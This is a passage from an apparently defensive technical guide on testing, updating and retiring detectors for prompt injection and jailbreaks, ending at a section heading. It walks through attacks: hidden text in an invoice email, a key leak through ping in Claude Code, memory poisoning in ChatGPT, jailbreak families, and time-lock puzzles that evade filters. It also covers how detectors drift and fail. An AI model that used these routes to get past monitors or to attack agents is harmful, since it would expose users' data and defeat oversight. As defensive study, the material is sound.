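Suppose a program writes 1,000 variants of the invoice email, and the team trains a guard on 800 and tests it on the other 200. The guard has not seen those 200 emails, but it has seen 800 that use the same trick. The result depends on what the team holds back:

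| Held back from training | What a good result shows |
|---|---|
| Some variants of every finding | The detector tolerates rewording |
| Every variant of some findings | The detector can catch other attacks that use a known technique |
| Every finding that uses one technique | The detector can catch a technique it has not seen |

Google splits its generated variants into training and validation sets, but Gavish doesn't state which split it uses. Promptfoo uses up to 500 examples of a vulnerability to write policies and up to 50 to test a policy, but doesn't state whether the two groups overlap.

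A held-back set also becomes a weaker test each time an analyst reads the misses and adjusts the rule to catch them, because the rule is then fitted to those attacks. The team can keep one set that rule writers never see and use it only before a release.

### Counting coverage by technique

Suppose a team has 40 findings that use eight techniques, and its detectors catch 36 of them:

| Technique | Findings | Caught |
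|---|---|---|
| False claim that the task is finished | 14 | 14 |
| Fake order from a superior | 9 | 9 |
| Imitation of a system message | 6 | 6 |
| Urgent appeal | 4 | 4 |
| Role-play | 3 | 3 |
| Encoded text | 2 | 0 |
| Instruction split across messages | 1 | 0 |
| Change of language | 1 | 0 |

The detectors catch 90% of the findings. But the four misses are the only examples of three techniques, so the detectors cover five of the eight techniques, or 62.5%.

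The 90% also depends heavily on what the testers happened to collect. If a program wrote 60 more versions of the false claim and the detectors caught them all, that figure would rise to 96 out of 100, but coverage by technique would still be 62.5%. PIPETTE found the same problem with large collections of repeated attacks.

Coverage by technique can rest on very few examples. If a detector catches three out of three role-play attacks, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. If it catches 14 out of 14, the lower bound rises to about 81%. Each result should therefore show the number of findings it is based on.

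Published tests show that a detector can catch some kinds of attack much more reliably than others. Lasso Security, which sells security products for AI, attacked a guard model called AprielGuard. The model caught 57.8% of attacks overall, but every attack written in Morse code or binary.

NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* gives results by type of attack for a sample chatbot running on GPT-3.5. NVIDIA used the testing tool Garak and added protection from NeMo Guardrails in stages. The table shows the share of attacks the chatbot resisted in four of the twelve families tested:

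| Attack family | No protection | General instructions | Plus limits on topics | Plus checks on inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for malware | 50.2% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Encoded text | 90.3% | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Prompts to complete offensive text | 92.8% | 69.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks | 27.3% | 40.7% | 61.3% | 52.7% |

The last stage helped or made no difference in eleven families, but resistance to "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks fell. An average across families would have hidden that drop. NVIDIA did not test whether the added protection also blocked legitimate requests.

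A draft update by NVIDIA uses a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B. With all protections in place, the chatbot scored 100% in 14 of 16 test families, but only 11% against one family of jailbreaks and 47% on controversial topics. Each score is the lower quartile for its family, so 100% does not mean that every attack failed.

### Why good test results may not carry over

**Prompts and permissions.** Even a small change to the system prompt can affect test results. In NVIDIA's draft scan, adding general instructions to an otherwise unprotected chatbot cut its score against one family of prompt injections from 100% to 10%. NVIDIA does not explain the drop. Permissions matter too, because if the test agent can't send email outside the company, the invoice attack will fail for a reason that doesn't apply to the live agent.

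A rule can fail silently when the live logs lack a field it needs. The hidden-text rule, for example, needs the email's formatting. If the live mailbox tool converts emails to plain text before the detector reads them, the agent still receives the hostile words, but the rule has no hidden element to find, so it will never fire or report a fault. The outgoing-invoice rule similarly needs the billing contact for each invoice. A rule should raise an error when a field it needs is missing, and the replay should include such a case.

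Many systems stream a reply to the user while the model is still writing it. The detector then receives the reply in pieces, and a forbidden phrase may be split between two of them. Software can also reassemble the pieces wrongly. The release notes in *NVIDIA/NeMo-Guardrails v0.15.0* list a fix for words that ran together in streamed output checks. A regular expression that expects a space between two words would miss them if the space were lost. Tests on complete, stored replies would not reveal either problem.

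Timing can cause a similar failure on inputs. Promptfoo lets developers run the guardrail and the model at the same time, but the model then receives the prompt even if the guardrail blocks it. Promptfoo tells developers to hold the reply until the verdict arrives. An agent would need to hold its tool calls too, or it might send the invoices before the guardrail blocked the request.

One of NVIDIA's guard models supports nine languages, including English, Spanish, Hindi and Thai. A company with Polish customers would need to test it in Polish before relying on it. Translating the recorded findings is an easy way to start, but the team should confirm that each translated attack still works on the unprotected system before using it to test the guard model.

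### Products that turn test results into live rules

Several companies sell software that automates part of this work. Promptfoo generates new policies from successful attacks. Check Point's *Integrating Red with AI Guardrails* explains how to adjust existing detectors in products that came from the security company Lakera. SPLX's *Introducing Policy Generator* (2025) describes a tool that drafts policies for other companies' guardrails.

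| Product | What it uses from the tests | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Successful attacks on one application | Written policies, which a language model applies |
| Check Point | The category and severity of each finding | Advice on which detectors to turn on and how strict to make them |
| SPLX | Test results and settings, such as canary strings and forbidden topics | A draft policy in the format of the customer's guardrail provider |

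#### Promptfoo

Promptfoo gives a language model five sampled attacks at a time to guide each policy. If there are more than 20 examples, Promptfoo processes them in batches of 25 and then merges the policies. At run time, regular expressions check each message first. A language model then compares the message with the policies and gives it a severity score from 0 to 1. The customer sets the scores at which the system warns or blocks.

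The policies come from attacks on one application, and Promptfoo's older documentation presents this as a way to limit false positives. Customers can now attach one guardrail to several applications, which weakens that advantage. A policy against role-play might suit a banking assistant but block normal use of a storytelling app.

The software does not generate rules for tool calls, so a customer would have to write the outgoing-invoice rule by hand. Promptfoo acknowledges that its guardrails block only patterns similar to those already found and that new types of attack require more testing.

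#### Check Point

Check Point's detector for prompt attacks has several levels of strictness. The recommended level is L4 ("Paranoid") for critical or high-severity findings, L3 for medium ones and L2 for low ones. Customers should start at L4 wherever testing found a weakness, and move to L3 if false alarms seriously inconvenience users. They then scan the system again and compare the results.

Severity can justify a stricter setting, but it does not indicate whether the detector recognises the attack. If the detector scores the invoice email near zero, even L4 may let it through. A second scan would reveal this, but it can't show how many false positives a stricter setting would cause, because a detector that blocked everything would also pass. Check Point advises customers to monitor false positives in production. Trying L4 in shadow mode first would spare users those errors.

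#### SPLX

SPLX converts each policy to suit the chosen provider, such as AWS, Azure or Zscaler. A rule to protect confidential text may become an input filter with one provider, a blocklist with another and a system prompt instruction with a third. These defences work differently, and the instruction depends on the model following it. A team that changes provider should therefore replay its findings even if the policy has not changed.

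#### Garak and NeMo Guardrails

The open-source alternative is to attack a system with Garak, protect it with NeMo Guardrails and repeat the attack. A pipeline from Red Hat connects the two tools with software that generates test prompts and runs the evaluation. One command can start the whole process, but people still choose and configure the guardrails.

According to PyPI, Garak labels its tests with the risks and techniques they cover, which makes coverage easier to count. But Erez and colleagues found that its default judges are often unreliable. Braintrust, which sells evaluation software, recommends reviewing the attacks that Garak reports as successful before adding them to a permanent test suite.

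#### Independent measurements

The documents from Promptfoo, Check Point and SPLX give no detection or false positive rates for the policies and settings they recommend, and cite no outside tests. Promptfoo's older page calls its false positives "minimal" without giving a figure.

Outside tests of ready-made detectors, including those by Liu, Lasso Security and Red Hat, don't measure how well a policy works when software writes it from one customer's findings. A customer can measure this by holding back some findings, generating the policy from the rest, and testing it on the held-back attacks and a sample of ordinary traffic.

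### How OpenAI and Google connect attacks to defences

OpenAI's automated attacker for the Atlas browser agent looks for attacks that can take tens or hundreds of steps. When it finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it, prioritizing attacks that still work. One such round produced a new version of the agent's model, which OpenAI released to all Atlas users.

The traces of these attacks also show OpenAI where to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context, and other safeguards outside the model. When the company sees real attackers use a technique, it can imitate that technique in its simulator and look for further weaknesses.

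Google combines a fast response with a slower one. In an emergency, staff can change the settings of a central policy engine or add a regular expression that blocks a known attack, without retraining the model. The engine controls when the system asks the user to confirm an action, how it cleans web addresses and which tools an agent may use in sequence.

For the slower response, a tool called Simula generates variants of the attack. Google uses them to retrain its classifiers, revise the prompts for its language-model detectors, and train its Gemini models to ignore injected instructions. It then tests each improved defence by simulating attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications, using the same test files each time.

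Neither company gives attack success rates in these accounts, so outsiders can't compare the two approaches or tell how much live detectors contribute. Gavish reports that the new process increased synthetic data generation by 75%, but this measures how much test data Google produces, not how well Google protects against attacks. Google's tests also use variants of attacks it already knows, so even excellent results would mostly show resistance to known techniques.

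### Official requirements and guidance

The EU's AI Act connects testing with monitoring for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Four of its articles matter most here:

- Article 9 requires providers to test the system before release and to reassess its risks using data from monitoring after release.
- Article 15 requires protection against attacks, including, where appropriate, measures to detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model fail.
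- Article 72 requires a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life.
- Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents.

An agent that summarises emails about deliveries would probably not count as high-risk.

Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet because an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. However, Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists Articles 72 and 73 as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in some regulated products, including medical devices.

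Technical standards are also late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards meant to help providers comply, and it covers quality management. Providers can also meet some of Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act where the two overlap, according to the text of the amending law on EUR-Lex.

Since August 2025, separate rules have required companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents. These duties don't apply to a business that builds a support agent with one of those models.

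Guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends evaluating a system's security, monitoring its behaviour in production, and planning for incidents and changes after release. The 2026 NIST report by Rao and colleagues describes obstacles to such monitoring but sets no requirements.

Neither the AI Act nor the NIST framework requires a detector for every finding or a replay after every change. But a team that does both will already have much of the evidence it needs to show that it tests its system and monitors it for attacks.

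## How detectors age and how live traffic renews them

A detector can pass every replay of old findings and still get worse on live traffic, because the test attacks stay the same while the traffic changes. This change, usually called drift, happens as attackers find new techniques, users bring new kinds of work, and developers alter the system that the detector protects.

| What changes | Effect on the detector | What the operator sees |
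|---|---|---|
| Attacks | It misses more of them | The same number of alerts, or fewer |
| Normal use | Its false positive rate changes, often upwards | More alerts, most of the extra ones false |
| The protected system | Either kind of error can increase | A sudden change after a release, or nothing |

Drift in attacks is the hardest kind to notice because a missed attack raises no alert. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that a classifier's block rate doesn't reveal this drift either, since a harmful item that gets through counts as ordinary traffic.

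### Measurements of drift

Few companies publish figures from live systems. Sangfor's 15 new threats arrived between April and June 2026, about one every four days. Ming and colleagues report that the company's staff could handle at most three or four a month before it automated retraining.

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Injections that Google judged malicious rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though most looked like experiments or pranks. The search began with known phrases, so it probably missed new techniques. It also doesn't show how many of the injections reached an agent.

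In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set detectors' thresholds to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated collection. One of the detectors, MTK, flagged 12% to 27% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model it protected. Because the two collections differ in kind rather than date, the result shows how much a change in users can matter but not how fast such changes happen. Resetting the thresholds on real prompts reduced the false alarms but left some families of attack mostly undetected.

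Malware research has longer records of how detectors age. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a classifier on the first three months of a 14-month collection and tested it on each later month. The threshold was meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files, but it flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. The share of each month's malware that came from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18%. The classifier caught 70% to 96% of this unfamiliar malware, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from families in the training data.

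The area under the curve (AUC), a common summary score, barely reflected these changes. It measures how well a classifier ranks malicious items above harmless ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance, and it never fell below 0.9986. Operators should therefore watch the share of traffic flagged at the threshold in use. Retraining every month raised the detection rate in the last two months from 96.2% to 99.5%.

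*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating every model update as a security event, and notes that new tools, prompts and documents can also weaken a defence. How a change to the protected system affects a detector depends on what the detector reads. A new model changes the activations that a linear probe reads, but a text rule still reads an email the same way.

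Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, imitated model updates by adding random noise to the embeddings that a toxicity classifier takes as input. The classifier's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, while its average confidence fell by only 14%. The paper reports that the noise rotates an embedding by about one degree, but its formula adds noise to each of roughly 900 numbers, which together would rotate it by about 30 degrees. Real updates also don't add random noise. The experiment shows that a broken classifier can remain confident, but not that a small update can break one.

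A product change can weaken a detector even if the model stays the same. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones, so a developer could weaken a probe by letting users upload longer documents. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so the team instead redesigned the probe to use the highest-scoring parts of a text, so that averaging over the whole text would not hide a short harmful passage.

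Replacing the model inside a detector carries its own risk. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, gave three reasoning models a limit of 16 tokens for scoring a prompt. None returned a valid score in 100 attempts, because hidden reasoning used up the limit. Software that treats an empty reply as a low score would let every prompt through.

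### JailbreaksOverTime

*JailbreaksOverTime*, the most detailed study of how jailbreak detectors age, assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated. The researchers took 76 exploits from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and drew ten samples for each day. Each draw had an even chance of favouring either the most popular exploits or those gaining votes fastest. The other 900 came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers confirmed them by hand. They then added a harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one. The harmless prompts came from WildChat.

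The researchers used the first month of data to train a detector based on a 3-billion-parameter model. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

#### Retraining on its own labels

Having people label every new prompt would be too expensive, so the researchers let the detector produce its own training labels:

1. Train the detector on one month of prompts labelled by people.
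2. Use it to classify the next week's prompts.
3. Add those prompts to the training set, treating the detector's verdicts as correct.
4. Retrain on the whole set, and repeat each week.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks on average over the test period. The retrained one missed 0.3%, the same as a detector retrained each week on human labels.

This works only while attacks change slowly. If a new jailbreak resembles the old ones, the current detector labels it correctly, and the next detector trains on it and can recognise jailbreaks that differ slightly more from the originals. If the jailbreak is too unfamiliar, the current detector labels it harmless, and the next detector trains on that wrong label.

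Results were worse when the detector started with only one week of human labels. Without retraining, this detector missed 4.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%. Retraining gave these miss rates:

| Retraining interval | With its own labels | With human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Monthly | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The detector's own labels gave almost no benefit when updates were further apart. A full month of initial labels made the method more robust, and monthly retraining then worked as well as weekly retraining in the final month of data. Keeping only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, to save computation, removed the benefit. At a false positive rate of 1%, that version missed 2.2% of jailbreaks, slightly more than the 2.0% missed with no retraining.

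The study covers single messages containing reusable jailbreaks written by people who did not know about the detector. An attacker who knew about it could change techniques abruptly. The simulated part of the data also makes the task easier, because each of the 76 exploits appears about 40 times on average. Much of the drift therefore comes from known exploits becoming more or less popular.

The share of attacks in the data also matters. About one prompt in six here is a jailbreak, so at a false positive rate of 0.1%, over 99% of the detector's jailbreak labels are correct. In the earlier example of a million requests a day with 100 attacks, under 9% were. If a detector retrained on its own labels from that traffic, most of the "attacks" it learned from would be harmless requests.

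#### Testing whether a suspicious wrapper works

The second method, called active monitoring, looks for jailbreaks by their effect. It needs no training on labelled jailbreaks:

1. A moderation model checks the reply to each prompt. The process continues only if the reply is harmful.
2. A language model separates the payload from the exploit, or wrapper.
3. The software puts ten other known-harmful questions into the wrapper, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small test model.
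4. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the software flags the wrapper as a jailbreak.

Counting the kinds of harm in the replies separates reusable jailbreaks from other harmful prompts. If the prompt is a long violent story, for example, the test model may ignore the new question and continue the story, so all ten replies contain violence and count as one kind. If the prompt is an ineffective wrapper, the model refuses the questions.

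Active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply, at a false positive rate of 1%. It missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts, but many of the extra misses were attempts that had failed. On familiar attacks it was less accurate than the retrained detector, which missed 0.2% at the same false positive rate.

It did much better on two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from the data. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each method caught:

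| Attack | Active monitoring | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 79% | 14% |

Its false alarms make it unsuitable for automatic retraining. The moderation model sometimes reacted to words such as "abuse" in ordinary text, including a summary of research on parents' awareness of child abuse. The test model also answered some harmful questions that contained no jailbreak. An analyst who reviews such a case loses a few minutes, but if the case goes straight into the training data, the next detector may learn to block similar harmless requests.

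Even with human review, flagged prompts need some sorting first. At a false positive rate of 1%, the system with a million requests a day would send analysts about 10,000 harmless prompts daily. Analysts could group prompts with similar wrappers and start with the wrappers that produced the most kinds of harm.

A team could adapt the method to prompt injections, though the researchers did not test this use. For the invoice email, the team would keep the false claim that the summary is finished, replace the order to forward invoices with several harmless test orders, and check whether an isolated agent obeys them.

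### Noticing drift without labels

Some monitors look for changes in a detector's scores. Leong compares the scores of the most recent 100 or 200 inputs with a fixed sample of earlier scores:

D = the largest value of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 90% of the earlier scores but 70% of the recent ones are at or below 0.2, the gap at that score is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. D is the largest gap at any score, and the monitor raises an alarm when D passes a threshold.

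In Leong's tests, the monitor detected 86.8% of the changes, taking about 40 inputs on average with the shorter window. But these were large changes, from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. On varied traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong reset the monitor using similar traffic.

Sandoval and Topcu use a small probe on a safety classifier's internal state to estimate how likely each of the classifier's verdicts is to be wrong. They track "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts separately, because a wrong "safe" verdict is a missed attack and a wrong "unsafe" verdict is a false alarm. When they gradually added one of ten unfamiliar categories of harm to the traffic, their monitor detected the change in all 100 runs, but the added items typically made up 11.5% of traffic by the first alarm. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a new technique could do a lot of damage without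 ever becoming that common.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) instead looks for changes in the incoming attacks. The operator uses its signal to decide when to escalate, add a new source of attacks or recalibrate.

Sangfor searches for groups of unfamiliar requests. It turns each conversation into a vector and finds the ten most similar training examples. The conversation's novelty score is its average cosine distance to those ten.

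The system keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples. It groups similar conversations and sends a group to staff once the group reaches 30. Staff decide whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in use, or noise. The minimum size saves them from reading thousands of oddities, but it also means a single invoice email would never reach them.

### From an alert or user report to a test case

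By reviewing alerts, a team can find false alarms and successful detections, but it needs other sources to find missed attacks. Users can report them. For example, a Sangfor customer might notice that the guard let through requests for help with gambling. The team can also read a small random sample of unflagged traffic, although rare attacks will seldom appear in it.

Suppose a developer has given the support agent a new tool for updating billing contacts. An employee then reports that the agent emailed a customer's invoices to a stranger. The report can become a test in five steps:

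1. The team saves the full trace and the system version before the logs expire.
2. An analyst confirms that it was an attack and checks whether it matches an existing finding. The trace shows that hidden text had the agent change the billing contact first and send the invoices afterwards.
3. A tester reproduces the attack with an invented customer and records how often it works.
4. The team finds out why the detectors missed it. The outgoing-invoice rule allowed the email because the attacker's address had just become the billing contact.
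5. The team adds the reproduced attack to its test suite and changes the rule to use the billing contact from before the run began.

The corrected rule will also hold some legitimate emails, such as when a customer gives a new billing address and asks for invoices to go there. That request should go into the harmless test set. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) likewise adds confirmed attacks to its classifier's training data as hostile examples and confirmed false alarms as difficult harmless ones.

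The older findings also need to be replayed, because Tehabsim and colleagues found that changing a detector's reference examples to catch more of one family of attacks could make it catch fewer of another.

### Retiring old rules

A rule that never fires may be useless, it may have stopped working, or the attack may be rare. If a rule checks 300 emails a day and hasn't fired in 90 days, the team can be 95% confident that it would fire on fewer than about one email in 9,000, which still allows about one attack a month. Before drawing any conclusion, the team should replay the rule's original finding to check that the rule still works.

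If the replay triggers the rule, the next considerations are how fast the rule runs and how many false alarms it raises. A fast rule with no false alarms can stay. A better reason to retire a rule is that the attack it detects is no longer possible.

For rules that seem to duplicate each other, the useful figure is the number of confirmed attacks that only one of them caught. This invented example covers three months of live traffic and replays:

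| Rule | Attacks caught | Caught by no other rule | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing invoices | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| Hidden text | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Exact text of the original email | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The exact-text rule caught no attack that the other rules missed and caused three false alarms, so it is the obvious one to remove. The hidden-text rule also caught no attack that the others missed, but it acts earlier than the outgoing-invoice rule, and keeping both provides a backup if one fails.

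Removing two rules at once can leave a gap even if neither was the only rule to catch any finding, because the two may have been the only ones that caught a particular attack. It is safer to remove one rule, replay all the findings and count again how many each remaining rule alone catches. Before removing a rule, the team can switch it to logging only. It should also keep the finding behind the rule in the test suite, so that a later replay shows whether the attack works again.

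### Protecting the updates

Hostile traffic can corrupt a detector that updates itself automatically. Three safeguards reduce this risk.

For each new training example, the team should record the source, the account that sent it, the date and the person who confirmed the label. The team can then limit how many examples come from one account, and remove them all if the account turns out to be hostile. Removing examples does not change a guard that has already trained on them, so the team also has to retrain. Sangfor trains every version from the same base model rather than from the previous guard, so it can discard a bad round completely.

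A person should confirm a new kind of attack before the system generates training examples from it, as Sangfor's staff do. Reviewers also need to check some of the examples labelled harmless, because a real attack mislabelled as harmless trains the guard to let similar attacks through.

**Fixed test sets.** A set of harmless inputs that live traffic cannot change shows whether an update makes the detector block more ordinary work, and a fixed set of attacks shows whether it misses more attacks. Sangfor releases a guard only if its F1 score reaches 95 on the new threat and falls by no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

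That limit applies only to the change from the previous version of the guard, so small losses could accumulate. A loss of 4 points in each of five rounds would pass every check but add up to 20 points. Comparing each update with a fixed older version as well would catch this. In practice, after six rounds, the scores of Sangfor's guard on six general benchmarks were between 0.2 points lower and 3.0 points higher than at the start, although one score fell by 4 points in the gambling round before mostly recovering.

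A fixed set of harmless examples gradually becomes less like current traffic, so the team also needs a recent sample that people have checked, and should set the threshold with that sample. If the new detector does well on the recent sample but flags much more of the fixed set than the old one did, someone should find out why before releasing it.

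## What pattern-based detection cannot do

Regular updates keep a detector current with known attacks, but it still has limits because it mostly judges new inputs by their resemblance to those attacks.

### Rewording keeps the meaning

A language model responds to the meaning of an instruction, so an attacker can change nearly every word and get the same result. The support agent may obey either "forward the invoices" or "pass the bills along", although they share only the word "the". There are too many possible wordings for an analyst to list them all.

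Matching fixed fragments, as *Polygraph* did for worms, works poorly on prompts because attackers can reword them, so it is better to compare meanings. Guard models do this to some extent, and fine-tuning in the Rapid Response experiment cut the success rate of unseen attack variants by 93.6%. Rewording is therefore less of a problem for guard models than for exact string matching, at least while the attacker keeps to a known technique.

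### The same sentence can be a request or an attack

A detector that receives only the words "forward the invoices" must return the same result whether they come from an employee or from hidden text in a stranger's email, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases. More training data cannot help, because the two examples have identical text and opposite labels.

Whether an instruction is suspicious also depends on the agent's job. An order to refund a customer is normal for a shop's agent but suspicious for a travel guide's. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) criticises the guard model PIGuard because PIGuard's developers measured false alarms on a general set of harmless prompts rather than against what a particular agent is supposed to do.

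One remedy is to check where each instruction came from. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) proposes listing the instructions the model has found and tracing each to its source, for example by searching for the same words in the email. The system would then block instructions from untrusted sources by default, which would stop the invoice email if the tracing worked.

Tracing is difficult, however. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, compares agents with web browsers. A browser usually loads a script from a known address, but a language model receives all its text in one stream. Agents also have to follow some outside instructions, such as those in add-ons that the user has installed.

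The source labels may also be wrong from the start. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that most systems trust whatever the user types. If the employee pastes the customer's message into a request, such a system will treat the attacker's words as the employee's.

### Harmful plans can consist of normal steps

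*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Instructions hidden in a code file caused the agent to read secret keys and then run `ping`, a standard program for testing network connections. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`, whose network lookup carried the keys to the attacker. Developers often read settings files and test connections, so neither step looks suspicious.

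The steps of an attack can also be spread across conversations. In an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, a hostile document or web page planted an instruction in the app's stored memories. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. Monitoring one conversation at a time would capture only part of this attack.

A rule that matches a sequence of tool calls can catch a dangerous combination only if someone has thought of it. An agent with 20 tools has 400 possible sequences of two calls and 8,000 of three. Information-flow control does not require anyone to list these sequences. It labels sensitive data when the agent reads it, follows the label through later steps, and blocks the data from leaving by any route.

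The language model is the weak point because it mixes everything it reads. If it reads an invoice and a delivery note and then writes a paragraph, the software can't easily trace each sentence to the document that influenced it. A cautious system would label the whole paragraph as sensitive and so block some harmless messages.

### Tests cannot cover every technique

If 300 independent attempts all fail, a red team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar attempts would succeed. The team can infer little from this about an attacker who uses a different technique, and nobody has a complete list of techniques to sample from at random.

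Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, against injections in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, an attacker with a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The real increase was slower, but a test that allowed one attempt per target would still greatly understate the risk.

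Adaptive testing has defeated many published defences, including most of a group of twelve that Narisetty and colleagues discuss. HARD also gave much less protection when attackers could revise their direct attacks.

Rules on actions, such as the outgoing-invoice rule, are less exposed to this problem, but only while the attack needs the forbidden action.

### A proof about learning signatures

Venkataraman, Blum and Song proved in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (2008) that an attacker can force any program that learns signatures to make at least a certain number of mistakes.

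In this model, every real attack contains the same *n* pieces of text, and the correct signature requires all of them. The attacker adds decoys so that the program has *r* equally plausible candidates for each piece, which gives *r*^*n* possible signatures. The program classifies one message at a time and learns the correct answer after each.

Suppose a signature has three pieces with eight candidates each, which makes 512 possible signatures. The attacker sends a message containing all the candidates for two pieces but only four for the third, so the message is an attack only if the real third piece is among those four. Either answer from the program would be wrong for some possible signatures, and each mistake rules out only half of the remaining candidates for that piece. The attacker can therefore force three mistakes per piece, or nine in total.

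The minimum is higher for a program that may make only one kind of mistake:

| Requirement | Mistakes the attacker can force | With *n* = 3 and *r* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | n log₂ r | 9 of either kind |
| No false alarms | n(r − 1) | 21 missed attacks |
| No missed attacks | rⁿ − 1 | 511 false alarms |

Operators usually want very few false alarms, so they are close to the second row. Making random choices doesn't help much, because the attacker can still force at least half of the nine mistakes on average.

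The proof assumes that the attacker knows how the program learns and can create convincing decoys. It also assumes, in the defender's favour, that every label is correct and the true signature never changes. Under these assumptions the program eventually learns the signature, and Venkataraman and colleagues name an existing algorithm, Winnow, that makes only slightly more mistakes than the minimum. Someone attacking a language model can switch to a new technique, so the defender may never finish learning.

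The attacker also has less power if the pieces of the signature rarely appear together in normal traffic. Let *d* be the largest share of the pieces that do. For a common class of simple classifiers, the minimum is then

log r / log (1/d).

For a signature with ten pieces and eight candidates for each, the minimum number of mistakes in the general case is 30. It falls to three if no more than half the pieces appear together in normal traffic. This gives some support to rules like the third draft for the invoice email, which requires a false claim and a command in the same hidden passage, because harmless emails seldom contain that combination.

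Ordinary attackers will not necessarily cause this many mistakes. Someone who copies a published attack, for example, has not planted decoys to mislead the program that learns the detector's patterns.

### A proof about filters

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, for some language models, an attacker can write harmful prompts that no filter can distinguish from innocent ones if the filter runs much faster than the model.

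The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. One kind uses repeated squaring. Start with 2, square it five times, and after each step keep only the remainder from dividing by 33. The results are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. The person who made the puzzle knows that 33 is 3 × 11 and can take a shortcut:

1. Multiply 3 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 20.
2. Divide 2⁵ = 32 by 20, which leaves 12.
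3. Divide 2¹² = 4,096 by 33, which leaves the answer, 4.

The shortcut saves nothing here. But with billions of squarings and a number too large to factor, the maker can still find the answer quickly, while everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle. A program that writes innocent-looking prompts normally uses random numbers to choose each word, and the attacker gives it the puzzle instead. The unsolved puzzle looks like random numbers, so the resulting prompt still looks innocent. The target model recovers the puzzle from the words, solves it and carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle and find the request.

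The result depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe.
- The filter does much less computation than the model and cannot see inside it.
- Innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a puzzle.
- The model recovers and solves the hidden puzzle.

The second assumption is often realistic, since guard models are usually much smaller than the models they protect, but it does not cover a linear probe, which reads the model's activations. The last assumption is the least realistic, and Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, argues in reply that an outside filter should work for every model, so one exception is enough. This is a good argument against guaranteeing that a filter will work,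 but it doesn't show how often filters fail on the models people use.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on the model's output, even filters that do more computation than the model. The result applies to harm that neither the model nor the filter can readily judge. Their example is a business plan that subtly leads a company to exclude certain kinds of client. They note that an output filter is easy to build when the harm is easy to recognise. Sending an invoice to an unapproved address is easy to recognise as harm.

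A filter can often recognise a jailbreak that an ordinary attacker has copied from a forum. Such attacks don't use time-lock puzzles, and neither proof gives a detection rate for them.

### Why rules are still useful

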